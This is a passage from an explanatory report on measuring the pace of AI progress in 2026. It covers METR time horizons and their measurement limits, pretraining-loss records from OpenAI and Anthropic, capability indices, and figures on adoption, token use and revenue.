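| 2024 and 2025, on the revised tasks | about 4 months | 8 times |
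| Reported in November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes 11 times as long in two years, while one that doubles every four months becomes 64 times as long.

The figures for 2024 alone and for early 2025 come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with a large expansion of reinforcement learning possibly raising the horizon to eight hours by August. The horizon reached only a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

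The faster estimates held up when METR changed its tasks. For the January 2026 revision, METR (2026) added longer tasks and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The new time horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error.

METR found that an exponential fitted the trend for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It rejects an S-curve partly because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

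### When the hard tasks run out

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, but even that set was nearly saturated by February 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that few tasks were left that could separate the best models. The set contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The 95% interval for the model's estimated 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest tasks were also the ones for which METR most often had to guess how long a person would take.

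In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected users, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A simplified example shows why the estimate becomes so unstable. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and its chance of success follows the simple curve from the first section, p = h / (h + t). Its estimated horizon h is 48 hours if it solves 15 tasks, 144 hours if it solves 18, and 304 hours if it solves 19. If it solves all 20, the data place no upper limit on h.

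If two of the 20 tasks have faulty scoring programs that reject every answer, even a model that solves all 20 gets credit for only 18. More capable models can't score higher, so the chart levels off at 144 hours as if progress had stopped.

It is just as easy to miss a real slowdown. The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at a doubling every four months. If the horizon had stopped growing that spring, the estimates for the next few models could have been much the same as on the old trend, and a reader of the chart would have had no way to notice the change.

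The chart also had very little data. Nguyen and Fithian describe Mythos Preview, added in May, as its last point. METR warns that it skips some notable models, and as of its last update, the page had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can't tell from such gaps whether models are improving.

In June, METR (2026) ran the unreleased model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR thought the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

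By September, METR's assessments relied more on information from Anthropic than on tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tasks itself. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". That judgement rested mostly on one test, a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had told METR. These assessments can detect a large improvement, but they don't give a number that can be compared with the earlier horizons.

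### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November, concluded that those skills are also getting harder to measure.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added some tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. It also says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly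 every 3.6 months.

A working week is roughly in line with the earlier trend. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours seven months later, while a doubling every seven months gives 24. The comparison is rough, because the tasks have changed and the February figure was very uncertain, but it doesn't suggest a slowdown. The pace has also been hard to predict. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but by March Cotra expected more than 100.

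Longer tasks are expensive to make. If four people each spend 40 hours on one task, METR has paid for 160 hours of expert work to time that one task. Cotra also doubts that hours will remain a meaningful measure for tasks this long. A team can divide a month-long project and finish it sooner, whereas two people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test. If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need.

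The update includes a second measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which METR models separately from the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian explain that measuring ability in human hours gives a unit people can interpret, but requires a human completion time for every task, which an index like the ECI does not. The reported 3.6-month doubling is in task length, so it can't be applied to the MCI.

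Some of the new tasks have no answer that a program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for scepticism about AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show that models were weak at this work in late 2026, but give little evidence of how fast they are improving at it. If every model scores zero, nobody can tell from the scores which ones nearly succeeded.

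### Which errors would change the trend

Many criticisms of the time horizon apply to its level but not its growth. If METR's estimates of how long each task takes a human were all double the true values, every model's horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects short tasks differently from long ones, or old models differently from new ones.

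*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this for the human times, which METR treats as exact. It allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the guesses. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a person who gives up after six hours would have needed longer to finish. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

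ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible error without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion among short tasks. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth that followed may have required less improvement than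 it seemed to. That can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, at 5.3 hours, is more than double GPT-5's horizon from six months earlier.

The objection about clean tasks is harder to answer. METR itself found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. If the horizon on messy work is always a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, it lags by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at a doubling every four months, but grows just as fast. If that fraction is shrinking, the horizon on messy work is growing more slowly.

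METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, which fits a roughly constant ratio between fields. But Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between extrapolated horizons and results inside AI companies is large and growing. The chart is good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified software work, but much weaker evidence about work that needs a person to judge it.

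People who need reliable results may care more about the 80% horizon, where recent gains look smaller. In METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, released before it corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, the 50% horizon was 14.5 hours, more than six times GPT-5's. The 80% horizon was 63 minutes, only two and a half times GPT-5's.

Some of that widening may come from the way METR fits its curves. It estimates a separate slope, β, for each model, and when few long tasks are left to fail, a handful of results can flatten that slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one β shared by all models predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model. The widening gap is therefore only weak evidence that reliability is falling behind, though this doesn't prove that reliability is keeping pace.

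METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would matter for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Based on GPT-5's curve, it would be about half a minute. To measure it properly, METR would need many very short tasks with almost no faults in them, because one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

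## Training compute and pretraining loss

Benchmarks and time horizons describe finished models, while training compute and pretraining loss come from earlier in development. Training compute is the amount of computing power a developer uses for training, and pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Estimates of training compute have been public for years. The leading companies said little about their pretraining loss until OpenAI published its record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed twelve days later.

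### Why growth in computing is not progress

Epoch AI's two growth rates, fivefold a year for the computing used in frontier training and 2.5-fold a year for quarterly chip sales, measure the resources that go into AI development. Training a model with five times as much computing adds to the first rate even if the model is no better than its predecessor.

Models can also improve without extra compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a 44th of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result, an improvement of nearly twofold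 a year. The models were tiny by frontier standards and the ten benchmarks fairly easy, so the factors may differ for large models.

Efficiency will matter more if the growth in computing slows, which it eventually has to. At Epoch AI's two rates, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year. A run that takes 1% of the supply today would need all of it in less than seven years. Long before then, growth in training compute would have to fall towards 2.5-fold a year. If methods kept improving as they did in Patel and Han's small models, the combined effect of computing and efficiency would fall from about ninefold a year to about fivefold, which is about a third fewer doublings a year.

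The total also combines different kinds of training. RL started as a small part of the budget, so for a while developers could increase it much faster than the total, but the gain from this catching up happens only once. For example, if RL used 1% of the compute and its share quadrupled every year, it would reach 64% after three years, and from then on it could hardly grow faster than the total.

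Some people who want limits on AI development would therefore rather track loss than compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a much better basis for limits because so much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss falls when a developer finds a better method, even with the same compute.

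### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate the loss, researchers take a text the model has never seen, look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that really came next, and average the negative natural logarithms:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

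In Raschka's example, the model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate", and the loss depends on the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, 50% adds 0.69 and 1% adds 4.6.

The table shows two models reading the same four tokens. They differ only on the last one, which is hard to guess.

| Token | Older model's p | −ln p | Newer model's p | −ln p |
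|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.92 | 40% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.30 | 18% | 1.71 |
| Average | | 0.91 | | 0.76 |

The formula e^(−L) converts a loss L back into a probability. The result is the geometric mean of the probabilities, a reasonable figure for the "typical" one. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the geometric mean rises from about 40% to 47%. The ordinary average of the four probabilities rises only from 54% to 56%. The two averages differ because the loss, and so the geometric mean, gives much more weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probabilities.

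Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is e^L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, and points out that compressing text and predicting it are equivalent. A well-designed code needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p. A million tokens take up about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 nats per token, and 137 at a loss of 0.76. To save those 27 kilobytes, a model must predict things about the text that the older model couldn't, such as what a function in a program will return.

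No model gets to zero, because some tokens, like the name a programmer picks for a variable, are partly arbitrary. Researchers usually describe the rest with a power law, where C is the computing used in training, L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and a and b are constants:

L = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

Under a power law, if training compute grows by the same factor each year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage each year. For example, if it starts at 0.50 and shrinks by 8% a year, the loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.037 in the second and 0.034 in the third. So the raw loss falls a little more slowly each year even when nothing has gone wrong, and an acceleration would be more surprising than a slowdown.

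### OpenAI's record

The record covers 13 base models (models after pretraining and before RL), all tested on the same fixed set of OpenAI's private code. Private code is a sensible test because it is less likely to have been included by accident in training data from the internet.

Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which did about as well as GPT-5.5 did fourteen months later. The models improve steadily starting with GPT-5.3. The drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra is very large, and there is a further gap between Astra and the unreleased model.

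Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it. At the old rate, a model that typically gave the right token a probability of 40% would reach 40.9% after a year, and at the new rate it would reach 46.8%. The old rate amounts to a total fall of roughly 0.08 over the three and a half years or so before the break, and the new rate to about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

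The sevenfold ratio between the two rates is approximate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the earlier rate because that rate is close to zero. With the later rate held at 0.156, lowering the earlier rate from 0.039 to 0.016, a difference of only about 0.02 a year, raises the ratio from four to ten.

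GPT-4.5 may account for some of the spread. Its low loss came late in the slow period, so it makes the early line steeper and the ratio smaller. If OpenAI had not released it, the break would look even sharper, although OpenAI's research would have been the same.

The dates are another weakness. Raschka describes the horizontal axis as showing the release or evaluation date, but a released model may have finished pretraining months earlier. If that delay shrinks, the trend looks faster than it was. Suppose two models finished pretraining a year apart, and OpenAI released the older one after six months and the newer one after three. They would appear nine months apart, and the rate of improvement between them would look a third too high.

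### Anthropic's record

On 4 December, Kaplan published the same kind of curve for Anthropic's models, partly in response to OpenAI. It also shows loss falling over time. METR then updated its post. According to Techkoll, METR's interpretation is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

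The two curves can't be put on one chart because the companies measured loss on different texts, and some text is easier to predict. The same model might have a loss of 0.5 on repetitive code and 2 on literary prose. A company that tested mostly on repetitive code would look far ahead of a rival that tested on novels.

Even on the same text, loss per token would depend on how each company's tokenizer splits the text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 200 on a page, but one tokenizer cuts the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, even though the models compress the page equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead avoids this problem, but only if everyone reports it that way and uses the same text.

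Comparing trends in loss between companies is safer than comparing levels, but it can still mislead. If one company's loss is already close to the lowest any model could reach on its text, its curve will flatten earlier. Readers can still learn a good deal from the two curves about whether each company sped up or slowed down relative to its own past.

### Did scaling hit a wall in 2024?

In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg also reported disappointing results at OpenAI and its competitors. Many readers took these reports to mean that scaling, the practice of improving models by training bigger ones on more data, had reached its limit. OpenAI released Orion the following February as GPT-4.5.

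OpenAI's loss record supports part of this story. In late 2024, OpenAI was struggling to improve its base models. Its main models gained very little from pretraining, and this continued for about another year after the reports came out.

But the reports were also about Orion, which had a much lower loss than the models around it. Training a larger model still worked, at least by the measure that pretraining directly improves. People were disappointed by how little they got for the money. GPT-4.5 scored about 137 on the ECI, roughly level with the older and smaller o1-mini, while Epoch AI gives the full o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.7. OpenAI could get more capability from RL than from a bigger base model, so it had good reason to focus on RL.

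Models can also improve with almost no reduction in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, but o3 scored about 20 points higher, nearly a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Epoch AI's own list has o3 at 147.1 instead of Lorica's 149, probably because of a revision to the index, but the gain is similar either way.

RL may not account for all of those 20 points. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, more compute at the time of use, and models that write out their reasoning before they answer all arrived within a few months of one another. None of these changes is reflected in pretraining loss, and their contributions are hard to separate because RL taught the models to use long reasoning well, and long reasoning takes more compute.

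By METR's reading, Anthropic's pretraining loss kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. This is a further reason to doubt that pretraining had reached a general limit, such as a shortage of good text, which should have flattened Anthropic's loss too. OpenAI's flat period looks more like the result of one company's difficulties or priorities than a limit of the method. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster than at any earlier time in the record.

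For most of 2024 and 2025, it was roughly accurate to say that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI. AI as a whole kept improving, and the best ECI score rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Ordinary growth in compute can't explain the break by itself. Under the power law, for the loss to fall seven times as fast, compute must double at least seven times as often. If OpenAI's old rate came from fivefold growth a year, the new one would need growth of about 78,000-fold a year (five to the seventh power). But if OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing by only 30% a year, sixfold growth would be enough. So either OpenAI found much better methods or data, or its pretraining compute had grown very slowly before 2026, or both.

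gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for both. gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also takes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In this account OpenAI fixed whatever had been going wrong, applied two years of ordinary research by people, and then used computing power that had been piling up in the meantime. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for the second, bigger run. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

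The timing makes it hard to explain at least the start of the break by AI speeding up the research itself. If the largest runs take three or four months, the methods for a model released in March 2026 had to be ready around the end of 2025. AI agents would have had to contribute a great deal during 2025, when they were much weaker. Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, so he seems to place most of AI's contribution to pretraining in the future. AI may still have helped with the later models, for example by finding faults in training code, without having caused the break.

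Anthropic's curve helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations. If AI agents were the main cause, the decline in Anthropic's loss should have accelerated about as sharply as OpenAI's, since Anthropic's researchers had agents at least as good. A backlog at OpenAI would have caused little or no acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline did accelerate, but less clearly, which suggests that the backlog accounts for most of the difference between the companies and that something else may have helped both.

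Capability scores show a similar pattern. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) separates the ECI frontier by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, also by about twofold. People credited coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, though nobody had credited them for the almost identical change at OpenAI. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have had the same one-off gain from RL, with Anthropic's coming later. If so, the apparent continuous acceleration is really two separate catch-ups. However, the data for each company are sparse, and the similar speed-ups could have different causes.

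The explanations lead to different forecasts. Over OpenAI's whole record, loss fell by about 0.2 in a little over four years, or nearly 0.05 a year. If the recent fall is mostly a backlog, OpenAI should return to roughly that pace once the backlog is gone, which would look like a sharp slowdown to anyone who had taken 0.156 as normal. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the fast rate should hold or increase. The unreleased model's loss is lower still, so by November there was no sign of a return to the old pace. That is also consistent with gw's account, because a company with spare computing power could scale up several times in a row.

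OpenAI may also have changed its training data. Patel and Han chose not to compare their own models by loss on a fixed text, because the models were trained on different data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it hasn't improved at anything else. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, and coding became one of the most profitable uses of AI. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data, the measured loss would fall. That drop would reflect a real improvement in programming but overstate general progress. Losses on several kinds of text, such as mathematics, news and conversation, would settle the question.

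### Could the break be a measurement error?

Some readers have worried that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it produced 3% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.90 would become 0.93 with no change in the model's ability, which would offset more than a year of improvement at the old rate.

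That could make the flat period look flatter than it was, and so inflate the ratio. But it can't explain the fall in 2026, which came almost two years after the switch. Only another switch, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens, would produce a fall like that.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that the test set is small. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the shape. If the set had only 100,000 tokens, and the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the random error in a model's average loss would be about 0.006. The real error would be larger because neighbouring tokens in a program resemble each other, but it would need to be around twenty times larger to match the fall of 0.12. Every model is also tested on the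 same tokens, so much of the error cancels when the models are compared.

A small set could also mislead by containing a lot of one kind of code, such as code for training models. If newer models have learned from many similar files, loss would fall more on that set than on a broader sample. As with benchmark contamination, outsiders would need to see the data to rule this out.

Overall, the evidence suggests that OpenAI's pretraining really did improve, and gw's backlog is the most likely main cause. The figure of seven times is much less certain, because it compares nine unusually good months with a period when OpenAI's pretraining was going unusually badly.

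### Why the ECI shows no matching break

Capability scores mostly haven't sped up, as they might have if base models really improved so much faster. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in trend in early 2026.

On 5 December, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing extra output tokens before they settle on an answer. Progress in using output tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly the same. The balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR published this as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports and which doesn't necessarily represent its view as an organisation.

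Whether this works depends on how much pretraining was contributing before the break. Suppose the frontier was gaining 14 points a year on the ECI, 2 from pretraining and 12 from better use of output tokens. If pretraining's contribution grew sevenfold, the total would rise to 26 points a year, which would be hard to miss. For the total to stay at 14, progress in using output tokens would have had to stop just as pretraining sped up. But if pretraining had been contributing only half a point a year, the total would rise from 14 to 17, and nobody could detect that in less than a year of scattered releases.

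The scores of OpenAI's own models fit the smaller contribution better. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from about 156 at the end of February to 169 by November, or roughly 18 points a year. That rate is approximate because Epoch AI revises old scores, but it is a little faster than the frontier's trend and far less than seven times as fast.

Another, simpler reason not to expect a clear break in the ECI frontier is that an acceleration at one company affects the frontier only while that company is ahead, and Anthropic set only some of the year's records.

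No one knows how many ECI points a given fall in loss should be worth. When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A fall of 0.05 might let a model start solving a whole class of problems, or it might only make the model better at predicting how OpenAI's programmers format their code.

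### Kaplan's case against relying on loss alone

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike most benchmarks, it hasn't saturated. But Kaplan objects to using it alone as the basis for limits on development. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale RL brought large gains in capability, on the ECI among other measures, with almost no change in loss. A limit based on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable.

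OpenAI's models show how badly such a limit could have gone wrong. Suppose every developer had agreed in mid-2024 not to go below GPT-4o's loss without stronger safeguards. GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit by a wide margin. But o3, which is much more capable than GPT-4.5 and has about the same loss as GPT-4o, would probably have passed.

Anthropic fears that such a limit would push companies towards RL. That could also make models harder to control, since RL, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems. Companies could also adjust the number directly, by training on less code to stay above a limit on code, or on more code to impress investors.

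Pachocki's proposal does combine loss with other measurements, so the two chief scientists disagree less than the argument suggests. Don't Worry About the Vase estimates that loss leaves out at least half the picture, but still wants every developer, including Google, to publish it. It says the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, as long as each company's can be compared with its own earlier ones.

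## Usage and revenue

Nobody knows what a given fall in pretraining loss is worth to a customer. Usage and revenue figures measure the pace of AI from the customer's side, by who uses the models, how much they use them and what they pay. These figures cover only models available outside the developer, so they don't reflect a stronger internal model until the developer releases it.

### People, working time and firms

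The simplest measure is the number of people who use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several American surveys, one of which found that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. That share can rise even if models don't improve, for example when a software company adds an assistant to a program people already have, or when people start using AI because their colleagues do. It must also level off once most people use AI, just as a benchmark score does near 100%. Someone who asks one question a week also counts as much as someone who runs coding agents all day.

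Hours of use are a better measure than the number of users of how much work people do with AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Those hours could double without changing the number of users. Hours are still an imperfect measure of the share of tasks done with AI, because an agent that finishes an hour's work in five minutes reduces the hours of use.

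Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nine tenths.

| Source | Period | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | September–October 2026 | A US business reports using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| US Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | The same, but firms with more staff count for more | 32% |
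| Ramp | September 2026 | A US business in Ramp's payment data paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | A senior executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | A respondent in one of 97 countries says their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% |

Most of the differences come from who was asked. The Census Bureau counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each, and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the bureau's survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. By contrast, 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis'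 *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only businesses whose payments Ramp, a financial technology company, can see.

A change in one survey question can also look like a jump in adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that adoption under the old question had grown by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a rate of a little under 10% just before the change. Under the new question, the rate was immediately 17.3%.

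The same survey had caused a false alarm two months earlier, in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Under the new question, AI use has risen in every size group during 2026 and has reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Among all US businesses, it rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Adoption was clearly still growing in autumn 2026, though the survey counts a firm that starts using a two-year-old model the same as one that starts using the newest.

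### Why tokens grow faster than anything else

Developers and cloud companies often measure usage by the number of tokens that models read and write. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to almost every company's models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructed OpenRouter's history from archived web pages. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, doubling about every ten weeks. The number of tokens Google reports processing across its products grew at least as fast.

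Usefulness has certainly not doubled every ten weeks. Agents use many more tokens for the same job, and by 2026 coding agents and general-purpose agents dominated OpenRouter's largest applications. Suppose a programmer pastes a faulty function into a chatbot and gets a correction, using 1,000 tokens in all. The next year the programmer gives the same fault to an agent, which searches the project, edits files and runs tests in 40 steps. At each step the model rereads an average of 25,000 tokens of code and earlier work, for a total of a million tokens. The agent uses a thousand times as many tokens as the chatbot did. It saves the programmer more effort, but far less than a thousand times as much.

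Token counts are also easy to inflate on purpose. Davies (2026), in *What to know for Week ending May 15, 2026*, compares relying on them to judging programmers by the number of lines they write, and mentions that Meta dropped an internal ranking of employees' token use after a backlash. Progress can lower the count too, because a better model may solve a problem in fewer steps.

### The case for revenue

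Tokens cost money, so customers have a reason not to waste them. In the spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game.

Companies pay for AI because it is useful to them, so if they pay more, it is probably doing more for them. Rising revenue is therefore good evidence that AI is useful, but weaker evidence that models have improved. If a tenth of potential customers buy a product this year and a fifth buy it next year, revenue doubles with no change in the product. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, calls this spread to new customers diffusion, and expects that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

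Todd's next premise is that the price of AI is probably below its value, because cheap open models force prices down. The evidence for this is strong. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year. At that rate, customers who wanted only the same quality as last year would have to buy 3.4 times as many tokens to keep revenue level. When revenue grows despite such price cuts, the growth understates how much more customers are getting.

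The most important premise is that revenue is hard to game. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark, but it can't make customers pay in the same way. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Most of that revenue therefore reflects recent decisions rather than old subscriptions that nobody has cancelled. This may change, because Anthropic is offering discounts to large customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

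Companies have some freedom in how they report revenue. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only the part it receives. If a customer spends $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI reports $80. Many published figures are also run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, so they depend on which weeks the company picks.

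Todd notes that revenue pays for computing power, which developers use to build stronger models. Revenue may therefore be a sign of future progress, as well as a result of past progress.

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and by August 2026 it was growing at a rate equivalent to 7.5-fold a year.

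### Subsidies, circular spending and scarce chips

Anthropic now charges customers far more than it spends on serving them. The common objection that AI companies sell below cost, at prices that can't last, was plausible for Anthropic in 2025 but no longer is. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, the company had $16.28 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier and serving costs only 2.35 times as high, so the company had spent nearly 90 cents per dollar the year before. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, but its revenue still exceeded its total computing costs.

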